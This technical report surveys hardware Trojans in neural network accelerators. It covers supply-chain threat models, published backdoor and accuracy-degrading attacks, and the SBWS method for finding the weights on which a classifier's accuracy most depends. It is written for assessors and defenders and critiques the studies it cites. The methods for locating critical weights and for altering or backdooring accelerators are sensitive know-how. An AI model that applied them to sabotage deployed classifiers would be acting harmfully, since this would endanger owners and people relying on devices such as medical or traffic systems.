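# Hardware Trojans that lower the accuracy of image classifiers by corrupting sensitive weights

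## Neural network accelerators, stored weights and hardware Trojans

A hardware Trojan is a malicious change to a chip's circuitry made during design, tool-driven compilation or manufacture. It can be placed in a neural network accelerator, a chip or part of a chip that runs trained networks quickly and on little power. An accelerator that classifies images multiplies pixel values by thousands or millions of learned numbers, called weights. Some weights are sensitive, meaning that altering one lowers the classifier's accuracy much more than the same alteration of a typical weight. A Trojan that corrupts a few sensitive weights during the computation can therefore lower accuracy a lot with little added circuitry, and without changing the file that holds the trained network.

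### From pixels to class scores

An image classifier takes in an image and returns one score per class, and the class with the highest score is its answer. *FINN-Tro* (Ahmed, Karki and Jungeblut, 2026), a study of Trojans that enter through a design tool, uses a small network. Its input is the 784 brightness values of a 28 by 28 pixel image of a handwritten digit from the public MNIST collection. These values feed a layer of 256 neurons, which feeds another layer of 256, which feeds 10 outputs, one for each digit.

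A neuron in this sense is a weighted sum. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and usually passes the total through a simple function. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative totals by 0 and leaves positive ones alone. Clements and Lao (2018), in *Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks*, write a whole layer as

$$H_l = f_l(W_l \cdot H_{l-1})$$

where $H_{l-1}$ is the list of values from the previous layer, $W_l$ the table of weights (with a constant for each neuron, the bias) and $f_l$ the function. With inputs 0.5, 1 and 0.2 and weights 2, −1 and 3, a neuron's total is 1 − 1 + 0.6 = 0.6. The digit network has 784 × 256 + 256 × 256 + 256 × 10 = 268,800 weights, leaving out the biases, and classifying one image uses each of them once.

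Convolutional networks, the usual kind for photographs, reuse their weights. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, often 3 by 3, across the image and computes a weighted sum at every position. The second network in *FINN-Tro* sorts 32 by 32 colour photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection into ten classes. Each channel of its first layer has 30 by 30 positions, so one weight in that layer enters 900 sums per image. An error in that weight is liable to affect all 900 sums, which the next layer takes as its inputs.

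Training sets a network's weights, which then stay fixed during inference, when the network classifies new images. In *Secure Machine Learning Hardware*, a review of attacks and defences, Lee, Ashok and colleagues (2024) point out that an inference accelerator does not normally update its weights, so a corrupted weight can affect every later answer, whereas a chip that is still training a network can often recover.

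### The path of a weight through the chip

Accelerators come in two forms. An ASIC (application-specific integrated circuit) is a fixed circuit manufactured for one purpose. An FPGA (field-programmable gate array) is a chip of reconfigurable logic that becomes an accelerator when its owner loads a configuration file. Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight* reports that both are used in phones, cars and other devices that classify data locally, and that many of the chips come from outside design houses and factories.

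Either form usually stores weights in fewer bits than software does. Neural network software normally works with 32-bit floating-point numbers, which take a lot of circuitry to multiply, so designers quantise the network by storing each weight as, for example, an 8-bit integer. Eight bits can hold the whole numbers from −128 to 127. If one step stands for 0.01, the chip stores a weight of −0.37 as −37. Some designs use far fewer bits, and the two networks in *FINN-Tro* are binary, with one bit per weight.

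The weight −37 is stored in external memory, normally DRAM on a separate chip, because most networks are too large for the accelerator to hold. It crosses a bus to an SRAM buffer on the accelerator, which is faster and smaller than the DRAM. Control logic then copies it into a register, a store for a single value, next to a multiplier. The multiplier multiplies the −37 by an input, say a pixel value of 100, and an adder adds the result, −3,700, to a running total. The completed total goes through the layer's function and becomes an input to the next layer.

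The multiplier and adder belong to a processing element, one of many small repeated units that work in parallel. Lee and colleagues describe the traffic between memory and processing elements as regular and predetermined, with no conditional branches in the accelerator's instructions. In a dataflow design each layer has its own processing elements, whereas a systolic design uses the same elements for one layer after another, so a Trojan targeting a particular weight there must also act at the right moment.

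The arrival of the target weights is hard to detect from inside the chip. Warnecke, Speith and colleagues (2023), in *Evil from Within*, point out that an accelerator receives the network in excerpts and keeps no record of which network, or which part of it, is passing through. Their Trojan therefore has to recognise its target weights from the incoming data alone. The advantage for an attacker is that changing the weights on the chip leaves the copy in external memory intact, so an owner who checks that copy with a cryptographic hash will find nothing wrong.

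### What a Trojan consists of and where it can enter

Engineers usually divide a Trojan into a trigger, which determines when it acts, and a payload, which does the harm. The trigger normally responds to a rare event, so that the chip behaves correctly in tests; Lee and colleagues found only a few designs that are always on. The Trojan in *FINN-Tro* has a simple trigger that counts classified images. One version fires on every N-th image, and another fires on the N-th and stays on. The payload changes the class scores in the last layer, so the Trojan can ruin accuracy without altering any weights.

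An accelerator passes through several hands before it reaches its user, and a change can enter at each of these stages:

- Purchased design blocks. Chip designers buy ready-made parts, known as IP cores, from specialised vendors. The whole accelerator may be such a part.
- Design tools. Software translates a trained network, or a description of a circuit, into the final hardware. Ahmed, Karki and Jungeblut altered FINN, an open-source compiler that turns quantised networks into FPGA accelerators; in their scenario the culprit is a rogue employee or someone who controls a component of the tool.
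- Integration. One company combines blocks from several suppliers into a larger chip, and design files travel between firms along the way.
- The foundry. The factory receives a finished circuit description and could change it before production. Packaging comes afterwards, and there a counterfeit chip could take the place of the real one.

According to Warnecke and colleagues, one dishonest party is often enough to insert a Trojan. That party's knowledge of the network would vary greatly depending on the stage at which they insert it.

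### Lower accuracy, backdoors and theft

Trojans in accelerators serve different aims, and a test that exposes one kind can miss another entirely.

The attacker's simplest aim is to lower overall accuracy on ordinary images, without much concern for which mistakes the classifier makes. At the extreme, accuracy falls to that of random guessing, which is 10% with ten equally common classes. *FINN-Tro* includes a version that lowers accuracy to about this level.

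A backdoor causes a chosen error on chosen inputs without affecting other inputs. Warnecke and colleagues built one into a commercial accelerator design, the Xilinx Vitis AI DPU, running a traffic-sign classifier. Their Trojan replaces 30 weights, 0.069% of the total, as they stream into the accelerator. The classifier then labels a stop sign carrying a particular pattern, which covers 6.25% of the image, as a right-of-way sign. Signs without the pattern still get the correct label, so measuring accuracy on ordinary photographs would not reveal the backdoor. The literature on backdoors also calls the pattern in the image a "trigger", but in a hardware Trojan the trigger is the circuitry that determines when the Trojan acts.

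A Trojan can steal a network's weights by leaking them through a hidden channel, which leaves the network's answers correct. The weights are worth stealing because training a good network is expensive. In computer security terms, theft breaches confidentiality, and the other two aims breach integrity. Some authors classify accuracy attacks as denial of service, because a classifier whose accuracy has collapsed is no longer available in any useful sense.

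### Trojans and memory faults

An attacker can also corrupt the weights of a Trojan-free chip after delivery by inducing faults. The best-known method is Rowhammer, in which a program repeatedly reads one row of a DRAM chip. The cells are so close together that this can flip bits in neighbouring rows, and the attacker doesn't need physical access to the machine. Lasers, electromagnetic pulses and brief disturbances of the clock or power supply can also cause errors.

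Rowhammer changes the stored copy of a weight, so reloading the network from a clean file repairs it. Reloading does not help against a Trojan, because the clean weights pass through the same altered circuit. A fault attack also requires some access to the machine while it is in use, whereas the Trojan is already in the chip when the owner receives it.

Researchers disagree about how practical Rowhammer is against neural networks. Lee and colleagues cite an experiment that flipped about 20 bits in 100 seconds or less. Warnecke and colleagues call the method unreliable and cite work in which a single flip could take days. These figures come from different experiments, and an assessor should probably not rely on either without knowing the memory in question.

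Research on faults is relevant to Trojans because it showed that the damage depends heavily on which weights are corrupted. Small random errors in the weights generally do little harm, but Lee and colleagues report that 10 to 20 well-chosen bit flips can reduce a quantised network to random guessing. Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization*, find that a handful of flips is enough, and their method needs no data to locate the critical weights. A Trojan designer faces much the same search for critical weights.

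Researchers use the term "Trojan" loosely in this area. *Deep-TROJ* (Ahmed, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), for example, uses it for a backdoor that an attacker installs by flipping bits in the main memory's page table, which records where data is stored. In this report's terms, that is a fault attack, because the attacker doesn't change the circuit.

### From altered neurons to altered weights

Work on Trojans in neural network hardware began in 2018, with several claims to be first. *PoTrojan* (February 2018) adds malicious neurons to a trained network without changing the existing weights. Its abstract presents this as an attack on the model, but *A Stealthy Hardware Trojan Exploiting the Architectural Vulnerability of Deep Learning Architectures* (2019) counts it as a hardware attack because the altered model is later built as a circuit. Hu-Fu followed in May and the paper by Clements and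 Lao in June. Warnecke and colleagues credit the last two papers with the idea of hardware Trojans against neural networks.

Clements and Lao designed a backdoor that alters the circuitry of neurons "without modifying any weights". They chose a trigger image, calculated which neurons in a given layer most influenced the network's answer for that image, and specified a change to those neurons' output that would take effect only when the image appeared. They tested this in software on seven-layer networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10. In the fifth layer of the MNIST network, which has 5,880 neurons, changing an average of 0.03% of them, or about two, was enough to make the network put an inconspicuous trigger image in some wrong class. Making it choose one specified class took 0.39%, or about 23 neurons. (The abstract gives the smaller figure for the specified class, contrary to the paper's results.)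 Predictions on the test images did not change. Clements and Lao did not study Trojans that target weights, expecting their impact to resemble that of software Trojans or induced faults.

In *Hu-Fu*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2018) combined a Trojan with specially trained weights. They trained a subset of a network's weights to misbehave, then froze that subset and trained the remaining weights until the full network gave correct answers again. When the Trojan is triggered, the processing elements replace the products of the remaining weights with zero, so only the misbehaving subset affects the output. On CIFAR-10, the full network had an accuracy of 91.78%, compared with 91.79% for an untampered one. With the Trojan active, it mistook aeroplanes for cars, or cars for aeroplanes, 92.6% of the time. HAMLOCK, the more recent attack in the Help Net Security article, also splits a backdoor between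 the chip and the model.

The Hu-Fu attack needs a corrupted model as well as a corrupted chip. The paper justifies this by arguing that hardware Trojans alone can break a system down or swap two class scores, but cannot lower accuracy slightly and remain hard to discover. It proposes a mild loss of accuracy as one use of the attack, but its experiments cover only swapped labels and backdoors.

Later work moved towards attacking the weights themselves. By 2019, published attacks included a Trojan in an accelerator's memory, and in 2024 Lee and colleagues cited several that change the value of a weight inside the circuit. The traffic-sign Trojan is also of this kind, since the owner's model is clean and only the chip swaps the 30 weights. But it was still used for a backdoor, and it relied on replacement values that the attacker had computed beforehand.

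Two studies from 2026 try to lower accuracy by altering a few weights, which Li and colleagues thought hardware alone could not do. Filip Grimsholm, Cassandra Westergren and Mahdi Fazeli of Halmstad University in Sweden and Ahmad Patooghy of North Carolina A&T State University presented one of them, *Tiny Changes, Big Drops*, at the 2026 International Symposium on Quality Electronic Design (ISQED). *Hidden Weaknesses*, IEEE's summary of the paper, describes earlier attacks on weights as mostly attempts to extract information. That understates the work of the preceding years, but the Trojan literature seems to have lacked a systematic ranking of weights by how much they affect accuracy.

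In the other study, *Robust Stealthy High-Impact Malicious Hardware Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, Frman, Moulood and colleagues (2026) introduce a search method called Sensitivity-Based Weight Selection (SBWS). Five of the six authors work at Tikrit University in Iraq and one at the University of Anbar. They posted the study on 5 June 2026 on Preprints.org, which marks it as not peer-reviewed.

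## Who could insert the Trojan and what they would need to know

A threat model is a description of who might attack a device, how they could reach it, what they know and what they want. For a Trojan that corrupts sensitive weights, getting the necessary knowledge is usually harder than getting access to the chip. Many firms could alter a chip before its owner receives it, but most never see the network it will run, and without the network they can't tell which weights are sensitive.

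### Writing a threat model for one device

Suppose a company makes a microscope camera that sorts tissue images into healthy and cancerous. The company trains the neural network itself but hires a design house to build an FPGA accelerator to run it. The design house writes the circuit description, so it could add a Trojan. It also has the weights, because the company had to hand them over.

*HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) assumes that a customer downloads a trained network or trains its own, then sends it to a hardware manufacturer for deployment. The manufacturer learns the architecture (the number, type and size of the layers) and every weight. It also has a few ordinary input images, because a hardware vendor needs some to check how the finished device performs. The threat model covers only custom accelerators for small devices, not commercial CPUs and GPUs.

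If the camera company buys a finished accelerator chip and loads the network itself, the chip's designers could still add a Trojan, but they would know nothing about the weights.

An attacker also has to know where the hardware will hold each weight when the computation needs it. For an FPGA, Amgain and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the memory layout and the path data takes through the circuit. For an ASIC, they assume that the attacker has access to the circuit description or the layout files. Attackers later in the supply chain have less of this knowledge. Lee and colleagues note that an attacker who alters the masks, the stencils a foundry uses to print a chip, does not fully know the design.

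An assessor can ask the same questions about every party that handles the chip or its design files:

- Which files or parts does the party handle, and could it change them without anyone noticing?
- Does it do its work before or after someone has trained the network, and can it reach the device again later?
- Does it have the architecture and the weights, and does it know where the hardware will hold them?
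- Does it have images like those the device will classify?
- What would it gain if the device became less accurate?

Few people would benefit from lower accuracy. A rival might profit if the camera gained a reputation for mistakes, and a state might want another country's image recognition to fail in a conflict. Warnecke and colleagues envisage nation-states and multinational corporations as the attackers, and consider the threat realistic for military and aerospace systems. The chip's supplier would risk its own business if customers traced the errors to it. Amgain and colleagues think customers would struggle to do so, since a failure that starts after months of use would look like a random hardware glitch.

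An attacker who would accept any failure has simpler options than corrupting sensitive weights. *Attacking AI Accelerators by Leveraging Arithmetic Properties of Addition* (2026) describes a foundry or block supplier that makes the multiply-and-add units wear out early, so that errors appear only after the chip has passed its tests. Lee and colleagues cite an experiment in which glitches in about 0.1% of an accelerator's clock cycles significantly lowered accuracy, even though the attacker knew nothing about the network. Targeting sensitive weights makes more sense for an attacker who wants to change very little or to control the size of the drop in accuracy.

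### The assumptions behind SBWS

The SBWS search requires an attacker much like the camera company's design house. Frman and colleagues call their attack white-box, the usual term when the attacker can see inside the target. Their attacker knows every layer, every connection between neurons, and the value of every weight and bias, and can add circuitry during design, manufacture or implementation. The owner can't see the change, and tests the chip against the original specification while the Trojan is dormant.

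The preprint also assumes that the attacker cannot alter the data flowing through the device after deployment, that ordinary testing covers 99% of common inputs but misses the rare condition that triggers the Trojan, and that the device does not monitor its weights while running. The threat model therefore excludes accelerators that check their weights at the point of use, and the preprint gives no evidence of how well the attack would work against them.

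Frman and colleagues list four ways to insert the Trojan: through a dishonest employee or contractor, an outside factory or vendor, a design block from an untrusted source, or a firmware update to a device already in use. The firmware update is a poor fit because it could change the configuration of an FPGA but can't add gates to an ASIC.

The paper is also inconsistent about how much the attacker knows. Its threat model assumes complete knowledge, but a table comparing its attack with earlier ones lists that knowledge as "Partial". The caption of another table calls all the listed attacks white-box, including a memory Trojan deliberately designed to work without any information about the network.

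The more serious inconsistency concerns the attacker's access to data. Frman and colleagues say the attacker cannot access the training or test datasets, because privacy laws such as the EU's GDPR and the US health-records law HIPAA restrict it. But their search requires a validation dataset, a set of labelled examples that developers keep apart from the training data to check the network. The search measures accuracy on these examples, alters a group of weights and measures again, so it cannot run as published without labelled data. In their experiments, they used 20% of each dataset for this purpose.

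The distinction between a validation set and a training or test set matters little here, because the validation examples came from the same datasets, and a law that keeps an attacker from getting one patient's images would presumably keep them from getting another's. Frman and colleagues also report using the validation split to measure accuracy after the attack. Their results therefore describe a better-informed attacker than the one in their threat model.

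### Whether substitute data could fill the gap

The attack could probably work without the original training data, since an attacker may be able to collect similar images, but Frman and colleagues did not test this. Warnecke and colleagues assumed that the attacker lacked the training data, so they built their backdoor from 30 photographs of stop signs that they took in their own city.

SBWS would need more images than that. In its standard setting, it keeps a group of weights only if altering them lowers accuracy by more than 0.5 percentage points. A single changed answer moves accuracy by 3.3 points with 30 images and by 0.5 points with 200. Labels would be less of an obstacle, because an attacker who has the clean network can treat its answers as correct. Tissue images are harder to get than images of stop signs, but the roughly 220,000 patches that Frman and colleagues used came from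 a competition on the website Kaggle.

The owner may also supply the data, because a hardware vendor needs sample inputs to verify a device. Lee and colleagues describe Trojans whose triggers depend on what the attacker learned from this validation data. They mention that giving the vendor test images that differ statistically from those the device will process in use is an easy but imperfect precaution. It might also make the attacker's ranking of weights less accurate, though they discuss it only for triggers.

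An attacker could also use artificial images. Many networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale intermediate values using averages and spreads recorded during training. The network stores these figures with its weights, and they roughly describe the training data. *ZeBRA* (2021) generates images that match these figures and uses the images to find vulnerable bits in the weights. *BDFA* (Ghavami, Sadati and colleagues, 2021) used much the same method to reduce the accuracy of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, from 75.96% to 13.94% with four bit flips.

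Both methods are for attacks that flip stored bits, but a Trojan designer could use the images in the same way. The method depends on the network having kept its statistics, but deployment software often merges them into the weights, and some networks never had any. Frman and colleagues describe their Fashion-MNIST network as having convolutional, pooling and dense layers, so it would have no statistics for the artificial images to match.

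An attacker might need no data at all. Galil and colleagues chose weights by their size and position in the network, without running it on a single image, and report that reversing the signs of two weights in ResNet-50 removed 99.8% of its original accuracy. They assumed the attacker could overwrite stored weights, and they worked with 32-bit numbers instead of the 8-bit integers common in accelerators. Still, these results suggest that an owner should not rely on secret training data for protection, and that keeping the weights secret is likely to matter more.

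### Chips built before the network exists

Warnecke and colleagues raise the main objection to Trojans that target particular weights, which is that an attacker at the design stage would usually have no weights to rank. The trained network usually doesn't exist yet when a firm builds the accelerator, and a different firm often provides it. Google designs its TPU, and Apple its Neural Engine, without knowing exactly which networks they will run.

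The attacker can postpone choosing the weights until after deployment. Before manufacture, the attacker adds a dormant, empty Trojan with room for a small number of replacement weights. Later, with the accelerator in use, the attacker obtains the network, works out which weights to replace and with what, and loads these values into the Trojan. The Trojan then swaps the weights whenever that network passes through the accelerator, and stays inactive with any other network.

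The attacker must therefore gain access a second time, to copy the network and to load the values. For a car, Warnecke and colleagues suggest a routine inspection, a break-in, a remote connection or an insider at the company that deploys the network. Different people can alter the chip and later access the car, and neither group needs detailed knowledge of the other's work. An attacker could put a dormant Trojan in every car of a model and activate it in only a few.

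How hard it is to copy the network depends on how the device stores it. An attacker with physical access can sometimes read it from external memory, although Lee and colleagues note that strong encryption prevents this. The attacker could also try to infer the weights from the chip's power consumption or electromagnetic emissions, but this is difficult because many processing elements work at once and their signals mix. In the first attempt on a commercial accelerator of unknown design, researchers did not fully succeed even with very basic networks. Attackers have had more success in working out the number and size of the layers, but that doesn't give them the weights.

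Someone with access to the device might simply alter the stored weights instead of using a Trojan. However, a hash check would detect that change but not the one a Trojan makes.

Warnecke and colleagues tested their traffic-sign Trojan on an FPGA board, using the commercial Xilinx design and a VGG-16 network. Quantising the clean network to 8 bits lowered its accuracy from 97.43% to 94.49%. When the Trojan replaced 30 parameters, accuracy on ordinary signs stayed at about 94%, and the attack succeeded on 78.15% of stop signs carrying the pattern. Replacing up to 100 parameters raised the success rate to only about 83%.

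Because this was a backdoor, Warnecke and colleagues looked for replacement values that would preserve general accuracy, whereas SBWS is meant to lower it. The experiment is evidence that a Trojan can replace specific weights in a network even if the Trojan's designer did not know the network in advance. It does not estimate how much an attacker could lower accuracy this way. In principle, someone could load the results of an SBWS search into a similar Trojan, but neither group tried it.

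The return visit is also the least tested part of the attack. Warnecke and colleagues reconfigured the FPGA instead of building a channel for loading new values, but an ASIC cannot be reconfigured. They argue that the attack would carry over easily to ASICs, but that the Trojan would then have to be programmable, so the attacker would need to include a loading channel in the chip from the start.

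Updates to the network also complicate the attack, because the attacker prepares the values for one version. Warnecke and colleagues tested this in software by training three networks for up to 20 more rounds. The backdoor still worked 79% to 92% of the time on average, depending on the network and the method. Frman and colleagues report no comparable test, so it is unclear whether a list of sensitive weights would survive an update as well. If the owner installed a completely different network, the old list would be useless.

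### Attacks that need no weights

An attacker who cannot learn the weights can corrupt something else. In *Memory Trojan Attack on Neural Network Accelerators* (2019), Zhao, Hu and colleagues proposed a Trojan in the memory controller, which handles traffic between the accelerator and its external memory. They assume that the attacker supplies the controller but has no access to the network's parameters or to the software that prepares the network for the chip.

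The Trojan gets the information it needs from memory traffic. Image classifiers usually end with fully connected layers, which read a lot of data for every value they write, so a high ratio of reads to writes suggests that the network is finishing one image and about to fetch the next. If the next image has a particular geometric pattern, the Trojan zeroes part of the feature maps, which are the intermediate values that one layer passes to the next.

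Zhao and colleagues zeroed a random portion of the values rather than selecting them by importance. When they did this in every convolutional layer, accuracy fell by more than 90% of its original value. They emulated this damage in software, but they wrote and synthesised the circuit to estimate its size. A year later, in *Practical Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Memory Trojaning*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) added a version that makes the classifier give a wrong answer chosen by the attacker. They again assumed that every part of the system except the memory controller is trustworthy.

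Both papers present their Trojans as a more practical threat than earlier ones. Hu and colleagues compare theirs with three attacks from 2018, including Hu-Fu and the one by Clements and Lao, and argue that each required access to the network, the design tools and the hardware. Their attacker needs access to only part of the hardware. SBWS is closer to the older attacks because its attacker needs the network's weights as well as the opportunity to alter the chip.

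A general-purpose accelerator can therefore be vulnerable even if its designers never saw the network. But unlike a Trojan that targets sensitive weights, the memory Trojan corrupts a large amount of data instead of a few numbers, and it acts only on images with the pattern. Accuracy on ordinary images does not fall, so the attacker has to get images with the pattern in front of the camera.

### Networks fixed when the hardware is built

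The objection that an attacker would not know the network is much weaker when a company builds an accelerator around one trained network, as is common with FPGAs. The compiler that Ahmed and colleagues compromised, for example, takes a trained network as its input, so whoever controls the compiler has the weights before the hardware exists. Amgain and colleagues make a similar point about FPGA design tools in general, which decide where each weight will go in the chip's memory.

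SBWS makes the most sense for this kind of device. Frman and colleagues match each sensitive weight to a particular register in the circuit, and the Trojan acts on that register. This works if the register only ever holds that weight. But they compare the size of their Trojan with that of accelerators in the style of Eyeriss, a research chip that Zhao and colleagues cite as an example of a design that processes one layer at a time. In such a design, a register holds many different weights while the chip classifies one image, and the preprint does not explain how the Trojan would distinguish between them.

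An FPGA can also be attacked after delivery, because someone who can replace its configuration file can add a Trojan to a device already in use. Warnecke and colleagues describe altering such files as tedious but well understood, and within reach of a powerful attacker. Manufacturers can encrypt the files, but the same paper cites work that broke the protection on widely used chips. An assessor's threat model should therefore include the people who update an FPGA device as well as those who built it.

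### Cases outside the laboratory

No hardware Trojan appears to have been confirmed in a neural network accelerator outside the laboratory. Amgain and colleagues argue that the threat is practical but concede a "lack of widespread observation of incidents" involving these chips. They instead cite documented backdoors in military-grade FPGAs and in secure boot modules, which check a machine's software as it starts.

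Those examples make it plausible that a chip could reach customers with a hidden function, but they are weaker evidence that someone in the supply chain would sabotage a classifier. A manufacturer can leave an undocumented way into its own product, for instance for testing, which is different from adding a circuit that corrupts weights. Warnecke and colleagues cite government concern and spending, including a 2005 report on microchip supply by a task force of the US Defense Science Board, but no attack on an accelerator. The experiments also fall short of a real attack, because Frman and colleagues only simulated theirs and Warnecke and colleagues altered a board in their own possession.

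The lack of known cases is not very reassuring, because few owners have the means to find a Trojan and many would blame a drop in accuracy on the network or on unfamiliar images. An assessor also has no past incidents from which to estimate the probability of an attack, but can establish which parties have the access and knowledge to carry out each kind.

| Attacker | Stage | Knowledge required | Can the attacker target sensitive weights? |
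|---|---|---|---|
| Design house that receives the customer's finished network | Design | Architecture, weights and where the hardware holds them; sample images help | Yes. Frman and colleagues assume roughly this attacker, but without the images |
| Someone who controls the compiler for a fixed-network FPGA | Compilation | The trained network, which the compiler receives anyway | Yes, although Ahmed and colleagues altered class scores instead |
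| Foundry making a chip for one fixed network | Manufacture | The layout, the weights and their locations | Only if the design files or an accomplice reveal the weights |
| Designer, block supplier or foundry of a general-purpose accelerator, with no later access | Design or manufacture | The circuit | No, because the network is unknown |
| The same parties, with access to the device in use | Before or during manufacture, then after deployment | The circuit at first; later the network and a way to load values | Probably. Warnecke and colleagues replaced chosen weights, but for a backdoor |
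| Supplier of the memory controller | Design | Typical patterns of memory traffic | No. The Trojan of Zhao and colleagues zeroes intermediate values |
| Block supplier or foundry that makes arithmetic units wear out early | Before fabrication | The arithmetic circuit | No. The errors come from worn hardware |
| Someone who can replace an FPGA's configuration file | After deployment | The file's format, the circuit and the network | Yes, with all three |

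## Finding the weights on which accuracy depends most

An attacker needs the network's weights to find the sensitive ones, but the owner already has the weights. The company with the microscope camera also has labelled tissue images, which its design house may lack, so it can rank the weights at least as well as the design house can. It can then protect only the most sensitive ones, which takes less memory and time than protecting them all.

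Chip designers already rank parts of a network to protect it against accidental faults. *Cross-Layer Optimization for Fault-Tolerant Deep Learning* (2023) describes a method that uses gradients to pick out important neurons, then protects more bits in them than in the others. *Sensitivity‑Aware Hardening and Run‑Time Detection of Stealthy Weight‑Drift Trojans in ML Accelerators* (2025), a master's project proposed by ISLAB/CAISR at Halmstad University, would apply the idea to Trojans by building integrity checks that cover only an accelerator's most critical weights.

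### Gradients and curvature

Weights are hard to rank by their effect on accuracy, because a small change to one weight usually leaves all of the classifier's answers the same. Researchers therefore often rank them by their effect on the loss, the number that training reduces. The loss is close to 0 when the correct class scores far above the others, and it grows as that gap narrows or another class scores higher.

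The partial derivative of the loss with respect to a weight, which engineers usually call the weight's gradient, is the rate at which the loss changes when only that weight changes. If the gradient is −0.1, raising the weight by 0.01 lowers the loss by about 0.001. Software can calculate the gradients of all the weights in one backward pass through the network.

A gradient is accurate only for small changes. For larger ones, the usual approximation adds a second term:

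$$\Delta L \approx g\,\Delta w + \tfrac{1}{2}\,h\,(\Delta w)^2$$

Here $\Delta L$ is the change in the loss, $\Delta w$ the change in the weight, $g$ the gradient and $h$ the curvature (the rate at which the gradient changes). Zeroing a weight $w$ changes it by $-w$, and flipping its sign changes it by $-2w$.

Take a classifier with two classes and look only at its last step. The margin is the correct class's score minus the other's, and the answer is right when the margin is positive. Suppose that

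$$m = 2.0\,x_1 + 0.1\,x_2, \qquad L = \ln(1 + e^{-m})$$

and that both inputs are 1. The margin is then 2.1, the answer is right and the loss is 0.116. Both weights have a gradient of −0.109 and a curvature of 0.097, but flipping their signs has very different effects.

| | Weight of 2.0 | Weight of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | −0.109 | −0.109 |
| Change when the sign flips | −4.0 | −0.2 |
| New margin | −1.9 (wrong answer) | 1.9 (right answer) |
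| Rise in loss, estimated from the gradient term | 0.44 | 0.022 |
| Rise in loss, estimated with curvature | 1.21 | 0.024 |
| Actual rise in loss | 1.92 | 0.024 |

A ranking by gradient alone would rate the two weights equally, although flipping the larger one does 80 times as much damage. Multiplying the gradient by the size of the change ranks them correctly, but the estimate for the larger weight is less than a quarter of the actual damage. Including curvature still leaves the estimate well short, because the curvature rises to 0.25 as the margin passes through 0. *QBitOpt* (2023), a method for deciding how many bits each part of a network gets, also notes that curvature describes infinitesimal changes, whereas rounding a weight to a few bits can change it a lot.

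The example has one image. Over a whole dataset, the gradient of a weight is an average, and training stops roughly where these averages reach zero, since some images would favour a higher weight and others a lower one. Galil and colleagues therefore drop the gradient term for a fully trained network. What remains for a sign flip is

$$\Delta L \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,h\,(-2w)^2 = 2\,h\,w^2$$

so the most sensitive weights should be those with the largest product of curvature and squared size.

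This reasoning comes from pruning, the removal of weights that a network can do without. In *Optimal Brain Damage* (1989), Le Cun, Denker and Solla used the curvature of the error with respect to each weight to estimate the harm of deleting it, instead of assuming that the smallest weights matter least. To save computation, they ignored interactions between weights. Hassibi and Stork included those interactions in *Second order derivatives for network pruning* (1992) and reported that the earlier methods often removed the wrong weights. They also point out that a small weight can be necessary for a low error. The drawback of their approach is that it needs a curvature value for every pair of weights, which is a trillion values for a million weights.

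Grimsholm and colleagues also rank weights by derivatives in their 2026 ISQED study. Their abstract describes "a novel sensitivity analysis method based on partial derivatives", and IEEE adds that the method ranks all the weights by their impact on the loss. The full paper requires a subscription, and neither public account gives the formula or the number of images. It is also unclear whether the score accounts for how far a Trojan moves a weight, which was decisive in the example above. Their Trojans corrupt weights gradually, and a gradient predicts the effect of one small step better than that of a sign flip. But as the steps add up, a ranking calculated on the clean network probably becomes less reliable.

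### How SBWS measures sensitivity

Frman and colleagues repeatedly describe SBWS as gradient-based, but their published algorithm computes no gradients. It only compares accuracy before and after a change. Testing weights one at a time would be slow, so it tests them in groups:

1. Measure the clean network's accuracy on the validation data.
2. Divide the weights of one layer into groups of 100.
3. Zero all the weights in a group, or flip all their signs, measure accuracy again, and restore the group.
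4. Keep the group if accuracy fell by more than 0.5 percentage points. Otherwise discard it.
5. Split each remaining group in half and test the halves in the same way.
6. Go on halving until single weights remain, then start on the next layer.

Laboratories do something similar when they pool blood samples and retest individual samples only if the pool is positive. If a group contains one sensitive weight, SBWS can find it with about 15 measurements instead of 100.

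Measuring accuracy avoids the problem in the worked example. A test that flips the weight of 2.0 shows that the answer becomes wrong, even if the derivatives are inaccurate. An assessor can also run the test with the actual chip's number format and any alteration that software can simulate.

The algorithm's stopping rule has a small flaw. The algorithm stops halving once the smallest remaining group has one weight, but a group of 25 doesn't split evenly, so other groups may still hold two. The algorithm then lists both weights, even if only one matters.

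### The cost of the search

Frman and colleagues report that the work in SBWS grows as O(log N × G), where N is the number of weights and G the number of initial groups, compared with O(N) for testing every weight separately. Despite the logarithm, the work still grows in proportion to the size of the network, because G grows along with N. With groups of 100, a million weights make 10,000 groups, so the first pass alone takes 10,000 measurements of accuracy, and ten million weights take 100,000. Grouping can make the search up to about 100 times faster than testing every weight separately.

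Each measurement also requires classifying the whole validation set. For the cancer images, that set is 20% of the data, or 44,000 patches, so 10,000 measurements would require 440 million classifications. A company could do this for a small network that it rarely updates, but probably not for a large one that changes every month.

Frman and colleagues timed SBWS on what they call small models and varied its two main settings. The figures are averages:

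| Search | Threshold (points) | Initial group size | Weights selected | Accuracy lost (points) | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every weight separately | – | – | 6.5 | 39.8 | 780 |
| SBWS | 0.1 | 100 | 8.4 | 40.2 | 120 |
| SBWS | 0.5 | 100 | 6.2 | 37.4 | 65 |
| SBWS | 1.0 | 100 | 4.7 | 32.1 | 45 |
| SBWS | 0.5 | 50 | 7.0 | 38.5 | 98 |
| SBWS | 0.5 | 200 | 5.1 | 32.0 | 50 |

In its standard setting, SBWS causes 2.4 points less damage than the exhaustive search and takes a twelfth of the time. If every measurement took equally long, nearly nine-tenths of them were made while splitting groups. Either many groups passed the threshold, or the networks were so small that splitting a few groups took longer than the first pass. Frman and colleagues do not give the number of weights in their test networks, so it is hard to predict from the table how long the search would take on another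 network.

With the threshold at 0.1 points, SBWS lowers accuracy slightly more than the exhaustive search does, but it uses 8.4 weights instead of 6.5. This is possible because the "exhaustive" search tests weights one at a time, not in combination. Testing every possible set of six weights would take about 1.4 quadrillion measurements even in a network of 1,000 weights, so no one knows how close either search comes to the most damaging set.

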